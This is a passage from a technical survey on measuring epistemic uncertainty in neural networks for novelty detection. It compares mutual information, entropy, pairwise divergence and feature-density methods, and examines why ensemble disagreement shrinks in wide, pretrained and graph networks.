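Uncertainty about a model's parameters can be very different from uncertainty about its predictions. A weight attached to a pixel that is always black adds to the entropy of the parameters but has no effect on predictions for familiar images. Mutual information (MI) is also only an estimate of how much unlimited data would reduce the predictive entropy. Suppose there are two labels, A and B, and the model considers every probability of A from 0 to 1 equally plausible. The predictive entropy is then 1 bit. If unlimited data showed that the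 probability of A was 0, the entropy would fall by the whole bit, but if the data showed that it was 0.5, the entropy would not fall at all. The MI of 0.28 bits is the average reduction over all these possibilities, so it can be far off for a particular input.

Bickford Smith and colleagues recommend starting from the decision a user has to make and the loss from getting it wrong. Squared-error loss leads to variance and logarithmic loss leads to entropy, so two users can reasonably prefer different measures. But a user who wants to detect novelty still has to test which measure works.

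### Comparing the models in pairs

MI compares each sampled model with the averaged prediction. Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023), in *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty*, object that this treats the average as if it were the truth. When half of the models give label A a probability of 0.99 and half give it 0.01, the average is 0.5, which none of them considers correct. They compare the models with each other instead:

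$$K = \mathbb{E}_{w}\,\mathbb{E}_{w'} \sum_y p(y \mid x, w) \log \frac{p(y \mid x, w)}{p(y \mid x, w')}.$$

Here $w$ and $w'$ are independent draws from the posterior, and the sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions. This pairwise divergence equals the MI plus the average divergence of the averaged prediction from each model's prediction, so it is never smaller than the MI.

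The two scores can rank inputs differently, even with two models and two labels. The scores below are in bits, and the pairwise average includes each model's divergence from itself, which is zero.

| Input | Label A, model 1 | Label A, model 2 | MI | Pairwise divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.53 | 1.27 |
| Q | 0.5 | 0.9999 | 0.31 | 1.66 |

On input Q, model 2 almost rules out label B while model 1 gives it an even chance, so the pairwise divergence is large. This divergence ranks P and Q correctly if Q is novel and P is familiar, but MI ranks them correctly if the reverse is true. The pairwise divergence also has no upper limit. Changing model 2's probability of 0.9999 to 0.999999 raises the divergence to 2.49 bits and leaves the MI at 0.31, so the divergence depends heavily on how close to zero an overconfident network's probabilities are.

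Schweighofer and colleagues tested both scores with ImageNet as the familiar data and ImageNet-O as the novel data. They also tried to detect images from ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that mislead classifiers. The table gives mean AUCs, including those for predictive entropy.

| Images to detect | Source of the models | Entropy | MI | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-O | Markov chain Monte Carlo | 0.609 | 0.675 | 0.689 |
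| ImageNet-O | Dropout | 0.631 | 0.682 | 0.720 |
| ImageNet-O | Ensemble of last layers | 0.600 | 0.561 | 0.605 |
| ImageNet-O | Ensemble of whole networks | 0.703 | 0.717 | 0.718 |
| ImageNet-A | Markov chain Monte Carlo | 0.677 | 0.785 | 0.792 |
| ImageNet-A | Dropout | 0.795 | 0.829 | 0.860 |
| ImageNet-A | Ensemble of last layers | 0.819 | 0.694 | 0.813 |
| ImageNet-A | Ensemble of whole networks | 0.887 | 0.890 | 0.880 |

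The pairwise score beat MI in seven of the eight rows, once by only 0.001. Its gains were largest with dropout and with the ensembles that differ only in their last layer. With an ensemble of whole networks, the usual choice, it did almost the same as MI on ImageNet-O and slightly worse on ImageNet-A. MI beat entropy in six rows, but ImageNet-O favours MI because the dataset's makers chose images that a classifier was confident about.

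### When average entropy works better

In a later study, *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*, Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024), from the same group, are more critical of both MI and the pairwise score. They start from the cross-entropy between the model that makes the prediction and the true model, which equals the entropy of the prediction plus its divergence from the truth. The true model is unknown, so they have to choose a stand-in for it, as well as the model that makes the prediction. For each role they consider a single fixed model, the average of all models, and a random draw from the posterior, which gives nine measures. When a random draw makes the prediction, the divergence is the MI if the average stands in for the true model, and the pairwise score if another random draw does.

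They trained networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and Tiny ImageNet in turn, and used the other datasets and a collection of scenes as novel inputs. They computed each score from ten models, obtained from an ensemble, dropout or a Laplace approximation. Averaged over dataset pairs, the measures of total uncertainty and the entropies alone had much higher AUCs than the divergences. In the abstract of the final version, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) list "the limitations of epistemic uncertainty measures" on novel data among their main findings.

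They suggest that entropy did well because these datasets contain little noise. If few familiar images are ambiguous, MI gains little by discarding the uncertainty within each model, and it loses the part of that uncertainty that comes from novel images. Andreas's ensemble, whose members all give uniform predictions on novel inputs, is the extreme case.

The finding has exceptions. The divergences did best when dropout networks trained on Tiny ImageNet had to detect CIFAR images. They were also much better at detecting slightly corrupted CIFAR-10 images, although this advantage disappeared as the corruption got stronger. The study also does not contradict Hofman and colleagues' result in favour of MI. They compared MI only with other measures of disagreement, and it can be the best of those and still be worse than entropy.

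### Which labels the models disagree about

An MI of 0.3 bits might mean that the models' predictions differ on which of two harmless diagnoses is correct, or on whether a patient is healthy or needs treatment. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (Toure and Stephens, 2026) therefore divides MI into a contribution from each label.

Let $p_k$ be the probability that a sampled model gives to label $k$, with mean $\mu_k$ and variance $\sigma_k^2$ across the models. With natural logarithms, the first derivative of the entropy $H(p)$ with respect to $p_k$ is $-1 - \ln p_k$, and the second is $-1/p_k$. No term mixes two labels, so the expansion around the mean is a sum over single labels:

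$$H(p) \approx H(\mu) - \sum_k (1 + \ln \mu_k)(p_k - \mu_k) - \frac12 \sum_k \frac{(p_k - \mu_k)^2}{\mu_k}.$$

Now average over the models. The middle term vanishes, because the average of $p_k - \mu_k$ is zero, and each square becomes a variance. MI is $H(\mu)$ minus the average of $H(p)$, so

$$I \approx \sum_k \frac{\sigma_k^2}{2\mu_k}.$$

With two labels, both probabilities have the same variance $v$, and the sum is $v/(2p(1-p))$, where $p$ is the mean probability of the first label. This has the same form as Jain and Bates's result for large training sets.

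The approximation is most accurate when the models' probabilities differ only a little. When two models give a probability of 0.7 and two give 0.3, the approximation is 0.115 bits and the exact MI is 0.119 bits. When the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, the approximation is 0.69 bits and the exact MI is 0.92 bits. Toure and Stephens use the next term of the expansion to flag labels for which the approximation is unreliable.

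Smith and Gal also related MI to variance, but they expanded the logarithm instead of the whole entropy. Near $p_k = 1$, $\ln p_k$ is approximately $p_k - 1$, so $p_k \ln p_k$ becomes $p_k^2 - p_k$. Substituting this into the formula for MI gives the sum of the variances, $\sum_k \sigma_k^2$, without the division by $2\mu_k$.

The division can change how two inputs rank. Suppose two models give label A probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 on one input, and 0.85 and 0.99 on another. The first input has the higher summed variance (0.020 against 0.010), but the second has the higher MI (0.057 bits against 0.029). The models give label B probabilities of 0.15 and 0.01 on the second input, which is a small difference in absolute terms but a large one for a rare label.

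Whether this is desirable depends on the task. The variance of a label with a mean probability of 0.01 cannot exceed about 0.01, so plain variance tends to give little weight to disagreement about rare labels. Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024) nevertheless prefer variance in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, partly because it doesn't change when the whole distribution shifts, a property Wimmer and colleagues wanted. In the paper's tests with ensembles of five networks, MI and variance performed similarly. With clothing as the familiar data and digits as the novel data, MI had an AUC of 0.895 and variance had 0.882. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and SVHN as the novel data, MI had 0.760 and variance had 0.761.

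### What the extra detail is good for

Toure and Stephens's clearest success is in deciding which predictions to refer to a doctor. They trained a Bayesian network to grade eye disease in photographs of the retina, with two grades that need treatment and two that don't. They referred the most uncertain cases and measured how often the network still called a serious case safe. Averaged over all referral rates, their error measure was 0.436 when they ranked cases by MI and 0.285 when they ranked them by the larger of the two serious grades' contributions. When they used dropout instead of their own Bayesian method, the figures were 0.425 and 0.419, so the advantage almost disappeared.

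In novelty detection, unlike referral, nobody knows in advance which labels a new input will affect. Toure and Stephens therefore add up all the contributions, which recovers an approximation to MI. One test used Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) as the familiar data and KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) as the novel data. The other used records of adults in intensive care, with newborns as the novel group. The table gives AUCs with their spread over five runs.

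| Score | Clothing or characters | Adults or newborns |
|---|---|---|
| Largest label probability, sign reversed | 0.665 (0.013) | 0.688 (0.030) |
| Summed variance | 0.710 (0.010) | 0.778 (0.015) |
| MI | 0.724 (0.009) | 0.802 (0.004) |
| Summed contributions | 0.735 (0.009) | 0.815 (0.017) |

The summed contributions had the highest mean in both tests, but their lead over MI is about as large as the spread between runs. With an ensemble on the medical records, the AUC was 0.750 for summed variance, 0.752 for MI and 0.753 for summed contributions. The summed contributions approximate MI, and an exact approximation would rank every input as MI does, so any lead must come from the approximation's error. That error may help, as Toure and Stephens argue it did with the clothing, but this is a weak reason to expect it to help elsewhere.

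Contributions from single labels detected unfamiliar inputs less well than the total mutual information. On the clothing test, the contribution from "bag" had an AUC of 0.683 and that from "ankle boot" had 0.537. On the medical records, the contribution from "death" had an AUC of 0.740. The breakdown can show a user which labels the models disagree on, but it doesn't improve detection.

Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, compared MI with the standard deviation of the sampled predictions on text. They trained models to judge whether film reviews were positive, then tested whether the scores could detect news articles. For an ensemble of five, the AUC was 0.658 for MI and 0.663 for the standard deviation, which is effectively a tie because the ensemble's AUC varied by about 0.01 between runs. For the other Bayesian models, the two scores differed by at most 0.003.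 The source of the models mattered more than the choice between these scores, with MI's AUC ranging from 0.613 to 0.658 across sources.

### Density in the network's features

MI and its rivals above use only the label probabilities at the end of a network. They all miss a novel input if every sampled model gives it the same confident label. In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021), Mukhoti and colleagues instead looked at the features that a single network computes just before it chooses a label. Their method has these steps:

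1. Train one classifier with residual connections and spectral normalization, two design choices that limit how much the network can distort distances between inputs.
2. Run the training images through it and record their features, taken from the last convolutional layer.
3. For each label $y$, compute the mean and covariance of its training features. These define a bell curve $q(z \mid y)$ over feature vectors $z$.
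4. Add up the curves, weighted by how common each label is, to get the density $q(z) = \sum_y q(z \mid y)\, q(y)$.
5. Compute the density of each new input's features. If it is low, treat the input as novel.
6. If it is high, use the network's label probabilities to judge whether the input is ambiguous.

The method needs no novel examples and only one network. Mukhoti and colleagues found that it performed on par with deep ensembles.

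Density can flag unfamiliar images that label entropy misses. Suppose an image has one feature, normally distributed with variance 1 and mean −2 for cats and 2 for dogs, and the labels are equally common. An image with feature 0 could be either animal, so its label entropy is 1 bit, but its density is 0.054, about a quarter of the density at the centre of either group. An image with feature 8 is almost certainly a dog under this model, so its label entropy is near zero, but its density is only 0.000000003. A low enough density threshold therefore flags only the second image, while label entropy flags only the first.

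This works only if novel images end up with unusual features, which is why the first step matters. A residual connection adds a layer's output $g(x)$ to its input $x$. Spectral normalization restricts the layer's weights so that $g$ cannot stretch any distance by more than a factor $c$. If $c$ is below 1, then for any two inputs

$$(1-c)\,\lVert x - x'\rVert \;\le\; \lVert (x + g(x)) - (x' + g(x'))\rVert \;\le\; (1+c)\,\lVert x - x'\rVert.$$

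The lower bound prevents the layer from giving different inputs the same features, while the upper bound prevents tiny changes in the input from producing very different features. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) compares networks with and without these bounds on points from two half-moon shapes. An ordinary network had low uncertainty everywhere except near the boundary between the shapes. A network with both bounds, followed by a Gaussian process, had close to ideal uncertainty. *Uncertainty Estimation by Density Aware Evidential Deep Learning* (2024) uses spectral normalization in the same way before fitting a density.

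With ten such layers and $c = 0.5$, the guarantee's lower bound allows distances to shrink to about a thousandth of their original size. The bound also applies only to distances between pixel values, so features learned to separate cats from airplanes and trucks may still map dogs to the same place as cats.

Deep Deterministic Uncertainty came last in a later benchmark of 18 methods, with an AUC of 0.675. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) tested the methods on ImageNet, using photographs corrupted enough to reduce accuracy by 27% as the novel inputs. The Mahalanobis distance, another feature-based method, came first, but it had an unfair advantage because its training had used the same level of corruption. It lost its lead when the corruption was one level stronger.

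These results show that a method can match ensembles in its original tests and lose to all its competitors in another. They don't show that density fails on new kinds of objects, since a corrupted image of a dog still shows a dog. The benchmark also doesn't clearly support MI. For methods that sample several models, Mucsányi and colleagues tried up to 14 ways of turning the predictions into a score, and the best was often not a measure of disagreement.

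### Are the two uncertainties separable?

The argument for MI over entropy assumes that MI and average entropy carry different information. Mucsányi and colleagues tested this by ranking the same images by each quantity. On ImageNet, the rank correlation was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods that provide both. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.88 for eleven of the twelve. At a correlation of 1, the two scores would rank the images identically, so MI would have no advantage.

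Some correlation is unavoidable, because ambiguous images are also rarer in the training data. Mucsányi and colleagues measured ambiguity by how much human annotators disagreed, and estimated that the rarity of ambiguous images accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. They attribute the rest to the formulas that split the uncertainty.

The way networks produce probabilities offers a further explanation. With two labels, a network computes a raw score and converts it into a probability $p$. A small change in the raw score changes $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times as much. If the sampled models' raw scores have variance $s^2$, the variance of $p$ is therefore about $s^2 p^2(1-p)^2$, and the approximation for MI becomes

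$$I \approx \frac{s^2\, p(1-p)}{2}.$$

For the same disagreement in raw scores, the MI is about 25 times as high at $p = 0.5$ as at $p = 0.99$. Entropy is also highest at 0.5, so MI and entropy tend to rise and fall together even if the disagreement in raw scores is unrelated to ambiguity.

Mucsányi and colleagues see more promise in combining separate methods. The Mahalanobis distance was almost unrelated to the annotators' disagreements, and its rank correlation with an ordinary network's uncertainty was only 0.15. A system could use the distance to detect novelty and the network's uncertainty to detect ambiguity.

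Researchers have recently questioned whether correlation is the right test. According to Toure and Stephens, de Jong and colleagues proved in 2026 that valid estimates of the two uncertainties must be correlated. De Jong and colleagues propose orthogonality instead, a criterion that no current method fully meets.

Toure and Stephens replaced between 10% and 50% of the training labels with random ones and measured how much the average entropy and the MI rose on clean test images. Ideally, only the average entropy would rise. When they trained a small Bayesian network from scratch on CIFAR-10, the MI changed by at most 0.04% for each 1% rise in average entropy. When they attached a Bayesian last layer to a frozen, pretrained network, the MI changed by 0.74% to 1.83% for each 1% rise. They attribute the difference to the frozen features, but the two networks also had different architectures,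 so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

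## Does the disagreement survive in large networks?

The case for MI assumes that a flexible network can fit its training data in many ways, so these fits should disagree widely on inputs unlike that data. The disagreement measured in real networks is often smaller than this suggests, and in several cases it shrinks as networks grow. Smaller MI does not by itself lower the AUC, which depends only on the order of the scores, but the AUC can fall if MI shrinks more on novel inputs than on familiar ones.

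### Confident regions far from the data

Smith and Gal mapped the MI of their dropout network for handwritten digits. They trained an autoencoder that describes each image by two numbers, so every image it can produce has a place on a flat map. At each point they decoded the image and computed the network's MI for it. The MI was low around the training digits, as it should be. But the map also had "holes", regions far from the data where the network was confident about images that looked like nonsense, including one that it labelled a 2.

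Smith and Gal blame the way dropout approximates the posterior. Dropout is a form of variational inference, which minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence of its approximate distribution $q$ from the posterior. This divergence heavily penalises $q$ for placing probability where the posterior has almost none, but only mildly for missing a region where the posterior has a lot. Suppose the posterior of a single weight has two equal peaks, ten standard deviations apart. A bell curve that covers only one peak has a divergence of 1 bit. A bell curve centred between the peaks has a divergence of at least 4.8 bits, because much of its probability falls in the gap. The approximation therefore covers only one peak.

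If the networks at one peak label a truck "cat" and those at the other label it "dog", the true MI is high. Dropout draws all its samples from around one peak, so they agree on the label and the estimated MI is low. More dropout runs don't help, because they sample around the same peak.

To remove the holes, Smith and Gal trained several dropout networks from different random starting points and pooled their runs. Even a small ensemble removed some of the holes, though they judged this from the map and did not measure the ensemble's effect on the AUC. They warn that the pool matches the posterior only if the posterior consists of many peaks of similar weight and training reaches each peak about equally often.

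### Larger networks and less data

Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, tested the expectations that MI falls on familiar inputs as the training set grows, rises as the network gets more parameters, and is higher on novel inputs than on familiar ones.

The first experiments used ensembles of ten ResNet-18 networks, a standard design for images, trained on subsets of CIFAR-10. MI on test images rose as the training set grew to 1,000 images, then fell as it grew further. With the smallest training sets, MI also did not separate the images that the ensemble misclassified from those it got right.

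For the main experiment they used simpler networks with two hidden layers, whose size is easy to change. For each combination of network width and training-set size, they trained an ensemble of ten networks and a separate dropout network, which they ran 30 times per image with half its hidden units switched off. They tested how well networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) detected pictures of clothing, and how well networks trained on CIFAR-10 detected SVHN house numbers.

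On MNIST, more data lowered the MI of familiar images, as expected, but so did more parameters. On CIFAR-10, the MI was highest along a diagonal ridge from small networks with little data to large networks with a lot of data. Large networks with little data should have been the most uncertain, but their MI was low, which is the "hole" in the paper's title. Accuracy didn't drop as the networks grew, so the larger networks were not simply failing at the task.

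On MNIST, mean MI was higher for clothing than for digits at every network size, although for ensembles the gap narrowed as the networks grew. On CIFAR-10, the AUC fell below 0.5 both in the hole, where networks were large and data was scarce, and in the opposite region, where small networks had plenty of data. In that opposite region, MI was low on familiar photographs and even lower on house numbers.

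Fellaji and Pennerath had no explanation for the second region. One possible cause is that the house-number images have less contrast than the photographs. The same differences between weights would then produce smaller differences in output, much as a ReLU network's uncertainty grows with the norm of its input. Their experiments don't test this.

Detection worked well for large networks trained on a lot of data, the usual case in practice, so the paper doesn't show that MI fails for all large networks. Its second expectation is also doubtful. With suitably scaled weights, a network's prior approaches a fixed Gaussian process as the network widens, so the MI of an exact posterior should level off rather than keep rising. It is unclear why the MI of trained networks keeps falling.

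### How averaging hides disagreement

Kirsch proposed an explanation that starts from an ensemble of ensembles. Take $S$ sub-ensembles of $M$ networks each, and treat the averaged prediction of each sub-ensemble as if it came from a single model. Let $p_{ij}$ be the prediction of network $j$ in sub-ensemble $i$, $\bar p_i$ the average within sub-ensemble $i$, and $\bar p$ the average over all the networks. The MI of all $SM$ networks is $H[\bar p]$ minus their average entropy. Adding and subtracting the average entropy of the sub-ensembles splits it in two:

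$$I_{\text{all}} = \underbrace{H[\bar p] - \frac1S\sum_i H[\bar p_i]}_{\text{between sub-ensembles}} + \underbrace{\frac1S\sum_i\Big(H[\bar p_i] - \frac1M\sum_j H[p_{ij}]\Big)}_{\text{within sub-ensembles}}.$$

This is the chain rule of mutual information. Learning which network made a prediction is the same as learning its sub-ensemble and then its place within it.

As $M$ grows, all the $\bar p_i$ approach the same prediction, because each is an average of $M$ independent draws from the same distribution. Their entropies then approach $H[\bar p]$, so the first part goes to zero and the second part approaches the full MI. The networks still disagree as much as before, but averaging removes their disagreement from the first part.

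For example, suppose half of all networks give label A a probability of 0.99 and the other half give it 0.01. With an unlimited number of sub-ensembles, the split in bits is:

| Networks per sub-ensemble | MI between | MI within |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| 12 | 0.06 | 0.86 |

The last column contains the average two-sample and four-sample estimates from the first section, where they illustrated the small-sample bias. On average, an estimate from $M$ networks is too low by exactly the MI that remains between ensembles of size $M$.

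Kirsch showed the effect on a sine curve with four training points, using ten sub-ensembles of up to 64 networks each. The sub-ensembles disagreed less as they grew, even far from the data. The same happened with random forests, which average many decision trees, so the effect doesn't depend on neural networks.

### Twenty-four networks, regrouped

Kirsch then took 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and grouped them, without retraining, into sub-ensembles of increasing size, from 24 of one network each to two of twelve. As the sub-ensembles grew, the MI of SVHN images shrank and the AUC for detecting them slowly declined. Kirsch describes the decline as modest, but large enough to separate the best methods from simple baselines.

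Averaging alone explains the fall in MI better than the fall in AUC. When the networks' probabilities differ only a little, the earlier approximation $I \approx \sum_k \sigma_k^2/(2\mu_k)$ applies. Averaging $M$ independent networks divides every variance by $M$ and leaves the means unchanged, so it divides every input's MI by about $M$. This preserves the order of the inputs and therefore the AUC. When the networks disagree strongly, the MI shrinks somewhat faster. In the table above, averaging twelve networks divides the MI by 15 rather than 12, so some inputs could change places in the order.

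The regrouping also reduced the number of groups from 24 to two, which makes the estimate noisier and lowers it further. In the same example, two groups of twelve would give an average estimate of about 0.03 bits instead of 0.06. Some of the decline in AUC may come from having fewer groups rather than larger ones. Comparing two groups of one, two groups of two, and so on up to two groups of twelve would separate the two effects, using the same 24 networks.

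### Less disagreement, better detection

Kirsch also repeated Fellaji and Pennerath's MNIST experiment with ensembles of ten networks at seven widths. The narrowest networks had 64 and 32 units in their two hidden layers, and the widest had 128 times as many. The table shows results for four of these widths, with clothing as the novel data.

| Width | Mean MI, digits | Mean MI, clothing | Clothing divided by digits | AUC of MI | AUC of entropy |
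|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ×1 | 0.0397 | 0.228 | 5.7 | 0.824 | 0.833 |
| ×4 | 0.0233 | 0.192 | 8.2 | 0.840 | 0.845 |
| ×32 | 0.0110 | 0.110 | 10.0 | 0.847 | 0.851 |
| ×128 | 0.0096 | 0.110 | 11.5 | 0.848 | 0.851 |

From the narrowest to the widest networks, the mean mutual information fell by 52% on clothing and by 76% on digits. The difference between the two means nearly halved, which Kirsch counts as further evidence of collapse, but the ratio of the clothing mean to the digits mean doubled.

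The AUC can rise even when every score falls. Suppose widening the networks lowers the MI of a digit from 0.04 to 0.010 and that of a shoe from 0.03 to 0.015. The shoe used to rank below the digit but now ranks above it, which is the correct order.

The gain in AUC is small, and most of it came from the first few increases in width. Still, it is hard to treat a fall in MI as evidence of worse detection, because the same fall accompanied slightly better detection on MNIST and worse-than-chance detection in parts of Fellaji and Pennerath's CIFAR-10 experiment.

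### Do wide networks average internally?

Each unit in a network sums the outputs of many units in the layer below, and many image networks also average features from different parts of the image. Kirsch hypothesizes that these operations make a wide network an "implicit ensemble" of smaller sub-models. If so, an ensemble of wide networks would be an ensemble of ensembles, and its MI would fall as the networks get wider, for the reason derived above.

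The MNIST results fit this only in part. Regrouping networks does not change their overall average prediction, so it does not change the predictive entropy of any image. But as the MNIST networks widened, the difference in mean entropy between clothing and digits fell by 43%, from 0.482 to 0.275, and the difference in mean MI fell by 47%. Averaging probabilities cannot explain the smaller entropy difference, but averaging the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities might, because it gives sharper predictions. For example, averaging probabilities of 0.99 and 0.5 gives 0.745, while averaging the raw scores behind them gives a probability of 0.91.

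Kirsch trained ten masks on a single MNIST network of width ×64, each removing some of the network's units, to look for hidden sub-models. The weights stayed fixed, and the training rewarded masks that classified digits well and differed from one another. The ten sub-networks had nearly as much MI as an ensemble of ten separately trained networks of the full width, and they detected clothing almost as well as an ensemble of narrower networks. However, their predictive entropy was a worse detector than the entropy of the original network.

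In another attempt, Kirsch took image models pretrained on ImageNet and removed the layer that averages features across the image. This gave a separate prediction for each tile, and Kirsch treated the tiles as ensemble members. Kirsch tested whether their MI could identify images that the model would misclassify, not whether it could detect novel ones. The extracted ensembles helped some models on some measures, but the original model's entropy remained competitive on others.

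Neither attempt establishes that internal averaging causes the loss of MI. A search that rewards diversity may find different sub-networks in any network with more units than it needs, whether or not the network's normal output averages them. Predictions for two tiles can differ simply because one shows an ear and the other shows grass, not because the parameters are uncertain. Kirsch accepts that the results are consistent with the hypothesis but do not prove it.

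Kirsch also suggests a link, which the paper calls speculative, to a theory of infinitely wide networks, and claims that in this limit every random starting point leads to the same function. That needs a further condition. For squared-error training run to completion, the theory gives

$$f(x) = f_0(x) + k_x^\top K^{-1}\big(y - f_0(X)\big),$$

where $f_0$ is the random function before training, $X$ and $y$ are the training inputs and outputs, and $K$ and $k_x$ are kernel values as before. At an input whose kernel values with the training data are all zero, the output stays at $f_0(x)$. Networks with different starting functions then still disagree there, so the claim holds only if they all start from the same function, such as zero.

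### Networks that agree by design

Agreement can also arise in networks that are not very wide. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026), Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy studied graph neural networks, which process data such as molecules and road maps. Each layer of these networks combines a node's features with those of its neighbours.

The experiments used ensembles of five ordinary-sized networks on eight datasets. In image classification, an ensemble typically gives the correct test labels about 20% more probability than a single network. For the graph classifiers, the gain was below 1%, and the mutual information rarely exceeded a tenth of its maximum. Averaging the members' weights usually produced a worse network than a single member, which suggests that the members had learned nearly the same function with different weights.

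Vieira and colleagues trace this to smoothing. Let the energy of a set of predictions be the sum, over all connected pairs of nodes, of the squared difference between their predictions. Suppose that every member fits the training nodes exactly, and that the members' average energy is at most $\rho$. The argument has three steps:

1. Each member's deviation from the ensemble mean is zero at the training nodes.
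2. The average energy of these deviations equals the average energy of the members minus the energy of their mean. The mean also fits the training labels, so its energy is at least $\mathcal{E}_{\min}$, the lowest that any fit can have. The deviations therefore have an average energy of at most $\rho - \mathcal{E}_{\min}$.
3. A deviation that starts from zero at the training nodes cannot become large elsewhere without changing between neighbours, which costs energy.

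The variance of the predictions, added up over all nodes, therefore satisfies

$$V \le \frac{\rho - \mathcal{E}_{\min}}{\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ is larger when the other nodes are better connected to the training nodes. For one unlabelled node between two training nodes with labels 0 and 1, the smoothest prediction is 0.5, so $\mathcal{E}_{\min} = 0.5$, and $\lambda = 2$. If $\rho = 0.6$, the variance at that node cannot exceed 0.05.

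On a map of road speeds, a Gaussian process designed for graphs became more uncertain away from the labelled roads. The ensemble's uncertainty was low almost everywhere and sometimes peaked at labelled roads. Smoothing, like the periodic kernel, can improve predictions while allowing little disagreement. The theorem applies only to node predictions, and it limits disagreement without showing how training would affect disagreement within that limit.

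### Disagreement in pretrained models

The question can be tested over a much greater range of sizes with large language models. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) compared public models that differ only in their random seeds, as well as less closely matched pairs, such as similar-sized models from successive generations. They also trained small models. They mainly measured disagreement by how much pooling the models' predictions lowers their average loss, and MI followed a similar trend.

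Disagreement fell roughly as $N^{-\gamma}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $\gamma$ lay between 0.08 and 0.20, so a model with ten times as many parameters would have 17% to 37% less disagreement. In the small models, more training data barely changed the disagreement after an initial phase, whereas an exact posterior would usually keep contracting.

Disagreement was also higher on specialised text, such as chess games, chemical formulas and computer-checked proofs, than on ordinary web text, which is the direction novelty detection needs. But an average over a whole collection doesn't show how well the score would separate individual unfamiliar texts from familiar ones, and a collection can be hard to predict without being new to the models.

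Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out that the members of an ensemble can share errors, which disagreement cannot reveal. They estimate that these shared errors shrink faster than the disagreement as the networks get larger, so disagreement accounts for a growing share of the avoidable error. How fast that share grows depends on how much of the loss is unavoidable, which is hard to estimate. If their estimate about shared errors is right, an ensemble of larger networks can have lower MI even though its MI reflects a larger share of its avoidable error.

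Few people can afford to pretrain several large models, so most copy one pretrained model and vary the copies. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that this removes much of the disagreement. If two models share the first fraction $s$ of their training and then see the remaining data in different orders, the share of disagreement lost, compared with independent models, is approximately

$$0.857\, s^{0.445}.$$

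Members that share half of their training lose about 63% of their disagreement, and extrapolating to 90% shared training gives a loss of about 82%. Disagreement fell by a further factor of two to four when the members differed only in LoRA adapters, which are small trainable matrices added to frozen weights. Rewarding members for disagreeing recovered part of the loss, but it made each member worse, which largely cancelled the benefit.

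These losses do not necessarily harm the ranking. The singular value ensemble of Turkoglu and colleagues factors each weight matrix of one pretrained image network as $W = U\Sigma V^\top$. All members share the fixed directions in $U$ and $V$, and the diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ contains the strength of each direction. Each member has its own $\Sigma$, bias terms and output layer. Each $\Sigma$ starts from the pretrained values with about 1% random noise.

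With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the novel data, the mean MI was:

| Method | Familiar | Novel | Novel divided by familiar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 0.110 | 0.354 | 3.2 |
| Singular value ensemble | 0.007 | 0.026 | 3.4 |

Turkoglu and colleagues calculated the ratios before rounding the means. The singular value ensemble had roughly one fifteenth of the MI, but its MI detected the novel images about equally well, as the earlier comparison with entropy showed.

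Another of their experiments shows how arbitrary the amount of MI can be. On photographs of flowers, the members stayed identical when there was no starting noise, and the MI was zero. Noise of between 0.1% and 1% gave a mean MI of about 0.039 and an accuracy near 95%. Noise of 10% raised the MI to 0.106 but lowered the accuracy to 76%. The training data were the same each time, so the MI depended on the starting noise as well as on how much those data left undetermined.

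LoRA ensembles also did well on the CIFAR task, with an AUC of 0.828 compared with 0.792 for the ordinary ensemble. Turkoglu and colleagues computed these figures from the largest label probability, so the figures show that adapters can improve detection but not that the adapters' disagreement detects novelty.

The ordinary ensemble in these comparisons also started from one pretrained network, so its members may disagree much less than independently pretrained networks would. The results suggest that varying a small set of weights can match fine-tuning all of them, but they don't show whether either approach matches an ensemble of separately pretrained networks.

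### What an ensemble's disagreement measures

Jain and Bates interpret ensemble MI in frequentist terms, as a measure of how much the predictions would change if one repeated the training. They group the ensemble into sub-ensembles, one for each reweighted copy of the data, and split the MI into a part between sub-ensembles, which measures the effect of reweighting, and a part within them, which measures the effect of the random seeds. This split follows from the same chain rule as Kirsch's.

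Jain and Bates estimated the ratio of the reweighting part to the seed part by fitting a line across test inputs, and the table gives their estimate for each of four tasks. The last column applies an approximate correction that they don't make. Averaging over the $B$ networks in each of the $B$ sub-ensembles doesn't fully remove the effect of the seeds from the part between sub-ensembles. When disagreement is small, the remaining effect adds about $1/B$ to the ratio.

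| Task | $B$ | Reweighting divided by seeds | After subtracting $1/B$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 10 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| ImageNet photographs | 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Skin lesions | 10 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| News articles | 10 | 0.42 | 0.32 |

The MI of an ordinary ensemble, trained without reweighting, ranked inputs much as the seed part did, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.96.

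Jain and Bates conclude that ensembles succeed because they capture most of an estimate that approaches the Bayesian MI. The theorem behind this conclusion assumes that the data determine one best setting of the parameters and that training finds it. Then the seed would make no difference, so the seed part would be zero. In the experiments it was the larger part, so the theorem doesn't describe these networks well.

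A Bayesian can reply that many weight settings fit the data about equally well. A true posterior would include all of them, and training from different seeds finds some of them. But training doesn't necessarily find them in proportion to their posterior probability. Disagreement between networks trained from different seeds can also shrink because of the architecture or a shared training history, even when the data leave just as much undetermined.

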